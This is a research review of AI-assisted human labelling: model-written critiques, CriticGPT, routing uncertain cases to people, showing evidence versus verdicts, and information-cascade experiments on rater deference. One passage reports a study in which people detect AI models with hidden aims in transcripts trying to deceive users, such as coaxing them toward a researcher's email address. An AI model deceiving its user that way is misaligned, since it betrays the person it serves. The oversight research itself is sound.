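A critique gives raters something to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested model-written critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Labellers listed the flaws in summaries of long passages. Some worked without critiques, while others saw up to eight and could adopt any of them with a click.

Assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Most of their critiques came straight from the model, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. To check whether labellers were accepting whatever the model offered, the researchers also used summaries in which the writers had deliberately planted a flaw. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted ones. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so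 assisted labellers found more real flaws without a much larger share of false ones.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on comparisons between answers, a task much closer to preference labelling. They scored one assisted labeller against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been noise. The researchers dropped this design because it needed far more labels to detect an effect. It may also have understated the benefit, because a labeller who used a critique to spot a flaw the five missed would have been marked wrong.

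Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that OpenAI had trained to find errors in code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code either alone or starting from a review written by CriticGPT. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough with its help than without it. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself but reported fewer imaginary bugs, so their main contribution was to filter its output.

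CriticGPT also seemed to find many errors that raters had missed in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers ran it on answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have swayed some second raters.

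McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, since testing this directly was too expensive. They warned that critics might remove some human biases while adding new, consistent ones. For example, if the same critic flags unusual but correct code for every rater, the reward model learns to penalise such code.

CriticGPT itself did not become a working product. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a whole codebase and run the code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It serves software engineers, not preference raters, but its designers faced the same question of when a suggestion is worth showing. They want a comment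 to appear only if

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth showing when it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. This assumes that somebody checks the comment. Engineers changed their code after 53% of the comments, but that doesn't show how many comments were right, because engineers can also accept wrong ones. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, particularly if teams treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. A rater could make the same mistake when a critic finds nothing wrong with a reply.

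### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A developer can also combine human and machine judgement without showing raters any suggestions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* before giving raters AI assistance. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

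The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which ranged from 50% to 100% because there were two possible verdicts. This confidence tracked accuracy fairly well.

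The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people recruited through Prolific, who could search the web but saw no suggestions, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of their labels was more accurate (the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7%) but still less accurate than the AI.

The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human labels for these sentences and the AI's labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People labelled 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, which adds 1.6 points overall.

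In cascade terms, this kind of routing means that the developer, not the rater, decides when to defer to the AI. The developer uses the AI's verdict directly where it is more accurate than a rater's, which avoids paying a rater to copy it. Where the AI is less accurate, the rater doesn't see its verdict and so cannot copy it.

However, with routing, raters never saw more than half of the AI's errors. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. These sentences did not go to raters, so no one could correct those errors. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

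### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

The second wave tested whether assistance could help people on sentences that were hard for the AI. This was demanding because the AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. "Evidence" meant quotations the AI had selected from web pages, always shown with its search results. "Reasoning" meant its explanation of whether each claim was true. Some groups also saw the AI's verdict, its confidence score or both. One group saw arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy. The instructions warned all assisted raters that the AI could be wrong.

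The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 hard sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. Results are split this way even for raters who did not see the verdict. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unassisted group.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
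| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

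The 45% follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The verdict and its reasoning therefore raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Evidence alone raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. It was the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The overall difference between evidence alone and evidence with reasoning and a verdict was not statistically significant, but the difference was much clearer on the sentences the AI got wrong.

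The groups given evidence, reasoning and a verdict saw the same kind of quotations as the evidence-only group. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the evidence were right 64% of the time, compared with about 45% for those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. So showing raters evidence does not protect them from the AI's mistakes if they also see its verdict.

Showing raters the verdict would look better with a more accurate AI. As a rough guide, assume the accuracies in the table stay the same whatever the AI's overall accuracy. Individual raters who saw the verdict and reasoning would then be more accurate than those who saw only evidence once the AI was right more than 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than either group. A developer who wanted the most accurate single labels would therefore have little reason to show raters the verdict,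 because they could show evidence when the AI was weak and use its verdict directly when it was strong.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing two candidate answers helped when the AI was right and had no significant effect when it was wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that assisted raters corrected fewer of the model's errors.

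Jain and colleagues then collected more labels from raters who saw search results and evidence. On the hard sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 84.5%. Combining these majority labels with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters. Some of this two-point gain may come from practice, because the researchers compared the new labels with unassisted ones from the first wave, and some of the new raters had taken part in earlier waves. The six-point gain for individuals in the second wave is a fairer measure of what evidence adds, because the groups compared there worked over the same period.

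### Bonuses, time and practice

A bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the verdict in Jain and colleagues' experiment, although better pay should have made raters check more if they were over-relying to save effort. Some raters were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, a much larger reward than the one in Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures. The bonus probably did change behaviour, because unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate with it and 61.4% accurate without it on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But on those same sentences, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did far worse than unassisted raters when both groups were offered the bonus.

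Raters also do not seem to have been simply saving effort, because every form of assistance made them slower, and copying a verdict without reading should have made them faster. Search results slowed them most, and evidence also added a lot of time, perhaps because raters opened the linked pages. Part of the benefit of evidence may therefore come from the extra minutes raters spent on each sentence, and a developer who pays by the hour pays for that time.

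In the third wave, the raters were more practised. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the hard ones, up from 67.3% in the second. Evidence no longer gave raters a significant advantage. The verdict with evidence, reasoning and a confidence score reduced their accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the reduction was not significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting assistance as raters improve.

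Both changes make sense given what raters already know. A beginner may not know what to search for, and a good quotation can supply what is missing. An experienced rater may find the same page unaided. Experienced raters also lose more accuracy by copying. Always copying a verdict that is 60.5% accurate lowers accuracy by about 7 points for a rater who is right 67.3% of the time, and by nearly 14 for one who is right 74.1% of the time.

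### Adding to a private signal or replacing it

In the cascade model, evidence that a rater can check raises q, but the rater still has to form a judgement, which the label records. A verdict leaves q unchanged and replaces the private signal above the deference threshold.

In the earlier example, five raters with q = 0.7 all copied a 75% accurate verdict, so their majority was right only 75% of the time. Suppose instead that the developer hides the verdict and shows only the sources the model found, and that seeing them raises each rater's own accuracy to 75%. Each label is as accurate as before, but if the raters' errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Because cascades are fragile, even modest checkable evidence could make a rater who was copying rely on their own judgement again.

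Shared evidence makes errors less independent. If the model selects a misleading quotation, every rater sees it, and by Dietrich and List's result, a larger panel cannot correct for misleading evidence. But the shared quotations did not make people err together most of the time, since a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%.

The third wave allows a comparison with raters who saw verdicts. Using majority votes instead of individual labels raised the combined system's accuracy by 0.6 points, both with unassisted raters and with raters who saw evidence. With raters who saw the verdict, reasoning and confidence score, it added only 0.2 points, although the cut-off in that comparison sent more sentences to people. Jain and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant, but copying would produce it, because a majority vote does not improve accuracy when the raters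 have all copied the model's verdict.

These results fit the cascade account's prediction about lost information better than its claim that raters defer rationally. Lower accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong doesn't by itself show a mistake, since even a rational rater will sometimes copy a wrong verdict. But average accuracy also fell in the third wave, even though raters could see that the AI's confidence was low and the instructions explained that they could read the score as its chance of being right. A person who weighed that information correctly would do at least as well, on average, as someone who ignored it. Some raters may have underestimated their own ability, in which case deferring was reasonable given what they believed. Otherwise, the verdict influenced them more than its accuracy justified, as the anchoring view predicts.

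### When there is no fact to look up

This kind of assistance suits fact-checking unusually well, because each sentence is either right or wrong and a web page can often show which. Preference labelling is only partly like this. If a reply gives the wrong date for a treaty, a quotation can show the error and leave the rater to decide how much it matters. But there may be nothing comparable to quote when two replies are equally accurate and differ in tone. A critique that calls a condolence note cold contains a judgement that the rater was supposed to make, even though it looks like evidence.

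Questions of taste also have no independent standard for deciding when the AI is wrong, so nobody could fill in the two columns of the table above for them. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences. If so, a suggestion that changes a rater's preference corrects an error only if it reveals something the rater would want to know, such as that the warmer of two replies contains an unsafe dose.

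The Skywork experiment used preference labels, but it gave annotators evidence and verdicts together. To separate their effects, a developer could take pairs where one reply contains a factual error, show some raters the relevant source and others only the model's choice, and compare both groups with unassisted raters. Pairs that differ only in style could serve as a control. Any shift towards the model's choice on those pairs would show its influence on raters' preferences, since there would be no factual error to correct.

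## Whether raters know something the model does not

A rater who copies a suggestion withholds information only if they had some that the model lacked. On a common-value task, whether they did depends on how often people are right where the model is wrong. On a private-value task, the developer wants the rater's own taste. No model can observe that taste directly, but the rater may not have a settled one to report.

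### How often people are right where a model is wrong

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues put 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to 420 crowdworkers who saw no model suggestions. The questions covered facts, science, long documents, reasoning puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. None asked for preference labels. The main test used 952 of the questions and left out one set of factual questions on which the model was almost always right.

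Shi and colleagues ran a larger study in summer 2026 with stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, though neither is its developer's strongest. The study's 3,957 items came from eight datasets related to AI safety. The table compares each model's answers with the majority answers of unassisted people.

| Share of items | GPT-5-mini (Xu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Shi and colleagues) |
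|---|---|---|
| Model right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Human majority right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Only the people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the model right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |

Both studies selected tasks by how well AI did on them, so the rise from 8.9% to 12.7% does not mean that people have more to add as models improve. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary labelling work. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI clearly beat laypeople. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected some on which it was right about 96% of the time, where people could have corrected at most about 4% of the answers.

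The first figure may also be too low. Xu and colleagues let unassisted participants consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, and anyone who took an answer from a chatbot would tend to share the model's errors. The participants were also laypeople, and some questions were on graduate-level science.

In Shi and colleagues' data, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate than they were. A developer who already has one model's verdict could therefore learn more from a person than from a second, more accurate model.

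### What happens to that knowledge when people see suggestions

Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model's main answer was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On those questions, 61% of answers still followed a suggestion.

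Suggestions improved majority votes much less than individual answers. The majority was right on 35.2% of these questions without suggestions, almost seven points more than individuals, and on 38.5% with them, only 0.2 points more than individuals. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with raters copying the suggestions.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern on their largest dataset, 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge. Voting added 10.8 points to individual accuracy when people saw no suggestions, 4.7 when they saw up to three candidate answers, and 3.9 when they worked through subtasks that the model had mostly pre-filled. This may be partly because people with assistance made fewer careless errors, so voting had fewer to correct.

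People also corrected fewer of the model's errors when they saw its suggestions. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted majorities were right 36.7% of the time, and majorities who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. As a share of all items, corrections fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy only fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss of corrections. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups separately and had no record of random assignment, so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop in corrections.

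Candidate answers lowered the majority's accuracy most, by 26.3 points, on questions that people could answer with a web search. The model that wrote the candidates had no access to search. Raters who would otherwise have looked up the answer may have settled for a candidate and so never acquired a private signal. That would fit copying to save effort better than rational deference.

### Knowledge or a different cut-off

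Some of the human advantage appears to be knowledge. In Xu and colleagues' transcripts of assistants with a hidden aim, people recognised attempts to coax a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links and code.

Other cases are less clear. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets asks whether a household robot should carry out a task. On one group of tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. People were more cautious in general, and a developer could get some of the same benefit by making the model more cautious.

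The cultural questions are similar. Each question offered four answers, any number of which could be true, but 93% had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. Requiring the model to choose a single answer might produce many of those 96 corrections without human labels.

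### Raters asked for their own taste

Private tastes make cascades harder to start. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, a vegetarian learns something different from another vegetarian's choice of restaurant than from a meat-eater's. Their survey describes a model by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers in which an option's value to a person is the sum of a common part and a private part. If private values range more widely than common ones, every choice stays informative and no cascade occurs.

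The same reasoning applies to a suggestion. Suppose that one of two replies, A or B, is better by one point for everybody, and that a rater's own taste adds anything from two points for A to two points for B, all equally likely. Each rater has a private signal about which reply is better for everybody, and it is 70% accurate. Without a suggestion, raters choose A 60% of the time when their signal favours A and 40% when it favours B. After a 75% accurate suggestion for A, they choose A 69% and 53% of the time, respectively. The labels still depend on what raters noticed, even though the suggestion's accuracy is above the deference threshold.

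If taste never adds more than 0.1 points, the cascade returns. A rater whose signal favours B still gives A a 56% chance of being better, which is an expected advantage of 0.125 points, more than any rater's taste can outweigh.

When a developer asks only which reply the rater prefers, the 1992 model does not apply, because raters share no correct answer that the suggestion could be evidence about. Some projects do ask this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries who were told to rely solely on their own opinions, and notes that "preference" data often follow an external rubric instead. *TasteRoute* (2026), a project on generated video, reminds annotators that there is no correct answer and checks that they understand they should pick the result they would rather receive.

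However, differences in taste make the labels harder for the developer to interpret. If half of the raters want brevity and half want detail, their pooled labels split evenly and look like noise unless the dataset records who gave each label.

### Guidelines that ask about other people

Asking which reply is good, or which one most users would want, turns taste into a question with a right answer. Suppose 70% of users prefer the same reply, but raters don't know which one. A rater drawn at random from all users can say which reply they like without help. If the guidelines ask what most users would like, the rater's own taste is only evidence about the majority, and it is right 70% of the time, so q is 0.7. A model trained on many users' choices might predict the majority's taste with 90% accuracy, in which case the rater should copy the model's suggestion.

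With the first wording, the developer learns that 30% of users prefer the other reply. The second wording leaves this minority out of the data because every rational rater repeats the model's prediction.

Researchers sometimes pose the second kind of question deliberately. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts on behalf of a persona described on the screen. Their instructions told them to judge which answer served that persona better, not which was correct. Even a question about tone then has an answer that doesn't depend on the rater's own taste, and a model that has read the same description may judge it just as well. Questions about humour can also have a set answer. Xu and colleagues list cartoon captions among the questions on which wrong suggestions misled people, and their benchmark had a fixed right answer for each.

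Expert comparisons often mix the two kinds of question. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. A rational rater would have more reason to accept the model's suggestion on the legal reports than on the arts reports, because a legal comparison is more likely to have a single right answer.

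One of Shi and colleagues' datasets consists of 800 pairs of chatbot replies, with labels scored against the preference of the person who had the original conversation. On the test pairs, the majority vote of unassisted raters matched that person's choice 46% of the time, no better than chance, and Sonnet matched it 53% of the time. Neither predicted the choice well, partly because the researchers had left out the earlier conversation.

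In one of these pairs, a user asks whether any studies have found that music has bad effects on hormones. Both replies make the same four points, but reply A ends by asking whether they resemble what the user saw in a movie. The original user and all three unassisted raters preferred A, though none of the raters was very confident. Sonnet's explanation for its suggestions described the movie question as out of place without prior context, and all three raters who saw it chose B. The user presumably remembered mentioning a movie, but neither the model nor the raters had access to that earlier mention. Shi and colleagues picked this example because suggestions changed the outcome, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

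Raters saw Sonnet's candidates in random order, with no ranking or confidence score. Even so, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another listed candidate was right, raters on this dataset chose the right one only 16% of the time. The explanations evidently revealed which candidate was Sonnet's top choice.

### Whether there is a preference to lose

A rater with no view of their own loses nothing by copying the model's suggestion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences by secretly swapping the replies they had chosen for the ones they had rejected. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed only the rejected reply, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. In 91% of the 200 swaps, they wrote a justification without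 objecting.

The swap results are weaker evidence that people lacked preferences than they first appear. The justification described the reply the person had originally chosen in 34.5% of the swaps, and clearly described the substitute in only 21%. Most of the rest were too vague to classify. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed it without saying so at the time. People may also have had a good reason for their choice but forgotten which of two similar replies they picked. Wu did not ask anybody to compare the same pair again, which would have been a more direct test.

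The experiment is more worrying for projects that show pre-filled choices, because if people will defend a choice they never made, they may also accept one a model made for them. Wu cites earlier experiments with photographs of faces in which a swapped choice carried over into later choices, so a false record can change a preference as well as conceal it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, which contain scores from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons. They matched similar items that the same person had scored and counted differences of at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the matched items were nearly identical, and 20% of the pairs differed by that much. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, but the matching was looser. Four of the seven pairs of prompts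 differed in meaning, so one prompt deserved a higher score than the other. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings three times, as 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems.

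Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish "non-attitudes", which are answers people give without having an opinion, from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems salient. Of 44 cases in which the same person gave very different scores to identical exchanges, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common either is among all labels.

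A rater with a non-attitude has a q of 0.5, so copying the model's suggestion loses no human information, although the dataset still records a human preference where there was none. A rater who is constructing a preference does have relevant values, and a suggestion that praises one reply's thoroughness may determine which of them the rater applies.

In PluriHarms, inconsistency was associated with lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not establish that the consistent annotators were right, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 cannot be very inconsistent, and removing people at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better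 reward models.

### Weak preferences and repeated labels

A person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent as a score gap of 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for constructed preferences. They reject it for non-attitudes, where there is no preference to average, and for variation that depends on the wording or order of the items, which averaging does not remove.

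Low agreement is also compatible with useful labels. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If each set of labels were right with probability q and their errors were independent, they would agree with probability q² + (1−q)². Agreement of 56.1% would then mean that each label is right about 67% of the time.

Aggregates of such labels can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and estimated preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97 between the two sets of estimates. That rules out pure noise but not a shared bias, because the halves would have matched even better if every rater had copied the same suggestions.

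The most direct evidence on individual preferences comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two replies to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They were asked which reply they would rather receive, so this is preference labelling on a private-value task. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

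They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for replies they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better, though the second figure is based on 29 pairs and is hard to distinguish from chance. If each person had a fixed preference and reported it with independent errors, then by the formula above a single report would be accurate 80% of the time overall, 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. People remembering their first answers would bias these estimates upward, and people switching to "about the same" would bias them downward.

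Raters therefore know their own taste better than a typical model does, but a good model can come close. On the strong preferences, an LLM judge given the participant's personal information predicted the choice 59.6% of the time. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%, close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own choices. A rater who felt unsure could reasonably treat a suggestion from a predictor that good as evidence about their own taste.

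Weak preferences are also the easiest for a suggestion to overturn. If 101 independent raters each choose A with a probability of 60%, the majority picks A 98% of the time. Suppose they all see a suggestion for B that shifts their log-odds by 0.5, as in the earlier anchoring example. Each rater then chooses A 48% of the time, and the majority picks A only about a third of the time. If each rater had started at 85%, the same suggestion would have lowered that to 77%, and the majority would almost never have changed.

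## Whether raters treat the suggestion as evidence

A suggestion can overturn a rater's weak preference because the rater takes it as good evidence or merely because it is on the screen. If raters defer rationally, a suggestion from a 90% accurate model should shift their log-odds twice as far as one from a 75% accurate model, and a suggestion chosen by coin toss should not shift them at all. The experiments that come closest to testing this used coloured balls, news stories, photographs and X-rays rather than pairs of chatbot replies.

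### Guessing the urn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the 1992 cascade model into a game. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, then publicly guessed which urn it came from. Participants guessed in turn, knew all the earlier guesses and earned money for being right.

As in the 1992 model, once the first two people have guessed the same urn, the third should copy them even after drawing a ball that favours the other urn. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made copying rational.

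People will set aside what they have seen for themselves when other people's choices are better evidence. But this does not show that they weigh that evidence, because someone who just joins the majority would make the same guess. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, note that rational play in the standard design closely resembles plain imitation. A run of identical guesses may also be a herd rather than a cascade. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by measuring participants' beliefs as well as their choices.

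### When people abandon their own signal

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind and worked out how often each participant's own signal was wrong, given what they could see. A rational participant abandons their signal once the odds against it pass 1:1, but the average participant did so only once the odds passed 2:1. When participants would have done better to follow others, they failed to do so most of the time. A rater with q = 0.7 who applied the same 2:1 rule would start copying suggestions only once they were more than 82% accurate, instead of 70%.

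The true gap is probably smaller. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' accuracy from the data, although the participants knew the true figure. In a small sample, private signals can by chance be wrong unusually often in a particular situation. Participants who stick with their signals then appear to be making a mistake that they had no way of noticing. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who understood the odds correctly but chose with some random error, Weizsäcker's method wrongly indicated a bias towards the players' own signals.

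Using the true accuracies and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they found that the average participant switched when their own signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6:1. Weizsäcker's estimate was 68%. Participants made the best choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others and 92% of the time when they should have followed their own signal. Most of their mistakes were in close cases, so when they should have followed others, they still earned 87% of what perfect choices would have paid. With the 61% figure, the rater with q = 0.7 would start copying at about 78%. The same researchers also ran one experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly vanished.

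Some of the remaining caution may be reasonable, because if earlier participants sometimes choose carelessly, their choices are weaker evidence than the theory assumes. *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings* (Conlon, Healy and Yoon, 2016) describes several studies that allow for such errors, and one of them still found that people gave their own signals too much weight.

Conlon and colleagues' own experiment suggests another explanation, a preference for one of the options. Participants could take a gamble that paid off only if a jar was red, or pass and receive nothing. Cascades of gambling should have been as common as cascades of passing, but they were almost four times as common because people liked to gamble whatever the evidence. Participants who gambled on a favourable private signal when earlier choices pointed the other way seemed to trust the signal too much. Once the researchers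 accounted for this taste for gambling in their statistical model, most of the apparent overconfidence disappeared.

Raters who like long replies would often reject suggestions that favour the shorter reply, and an analyst who ignored length would wrongly conclude that these raters trusted their own judgement over the model's suggestion. A model's suggestion differs from a stranger's guess because it is offered as advice. According to Conlon and colleagues' review, one experiment found that people respond more strongly to advice than to simply seeing someone else's decision.

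### Mistaking copies for evidence

People can give too little weight to any single choice they see and still give too much to a crowd's choices. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models people who assume that everyone before them acted only on private information. When 100 diners in a row choose the same restaurant, a naive observer infers 100 favourable signals, while a rational observer infers only two, because everyone from the third diner on was copying.

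The mistake compounds when people can express exactly how strongly they believe something. The second person's action already includes the first person's signal, so a naive third person who adds up both actions counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. A few misleading early signals can outweigh any number of later ones. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, the crowd became certain of the wrong answer 11% of the time in a setting where rational people always reach the right one.

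Eyster and colleagues tested for this error with a game that needed only arithmetic. Each participant received a private whole number, saw earlier participants' entries, and had to enter the sum of their own private number and those of everyone before them. When participants moved one at a time, they could get the right answer by adding their own number to the latest entry, and 75% did so. Participants earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

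In another version, four people made their entries at the same time in each round. The four entries in round two each included all four numbers from round one, so participants in round three had to add up the round-two entries and then subtract three times the sum of the round-one entries. They subtracted anything in only about 35% of cases, and less often in later rounds. Most games ended with entries about ten times as far from zero as they should have been. Participants would have earned more by reporting their own number and ignoring everyone else's.

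A reviewer of preference labels can make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer sees a 75% accurate suggestion for A and four assisted labels that copy it. The copies add no evidence, so the evidence for A is worth 1.10 in log-odds. A naive reviewer treats each label as the independent judgement of someone with q = 0.7, which adds another 3.39 and raises the apparent probability of A to 98.9%. If the reviewer's own reading makes B 90% likely (2.20 in log-odds), they should overrule the suggestion, but a naive reviewer will accept it. Each additional copy makes a naive cascade harder to break, unlike a rational one.

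### Eleven readers and a news story

Lu and colleagues tested their version of the cascade model on data from an earlier experiment about news, which had 480 sequences of 11 people. Each person judged whether a story was true, saw the final verdicts of the people before them, and then gave their own final verdict. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw an AI verdict before their first judgement, and in the rest they saw it afterwards.

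The AI was right 75% of the time. A pilot study had estimated that people's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. One AI verdict was therefore worth about 18 of those impressions as evidence, and everyone should have copied it. The figure of 18 is sensitive to small errors in the pilot estimate. If people were really right 55% of the time, it would fall to 5.5, but everyone should still have copied the AI.

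People took the AI's suggestions into account but did not defer to them fully. The people in a sequence rarely all agreed with the AI, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell well below 50% in both groups that saw its suggestions.

To measure how much each source counted, Lu and colleagues fitted this equation to the final verdicts:

log-odds of answering "true" = constant + β(own) × own impression + β(AI) × AI verdict + β(peers) × net earlier verdicts

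A person's own impression and the AI verdict each count as +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". Net earlier verdicts are the number of earlier people who answered "true" minus the number who answered "false". People choose with some randomness, which scales all the weights together, so only the ratios between the weights are meaningful.

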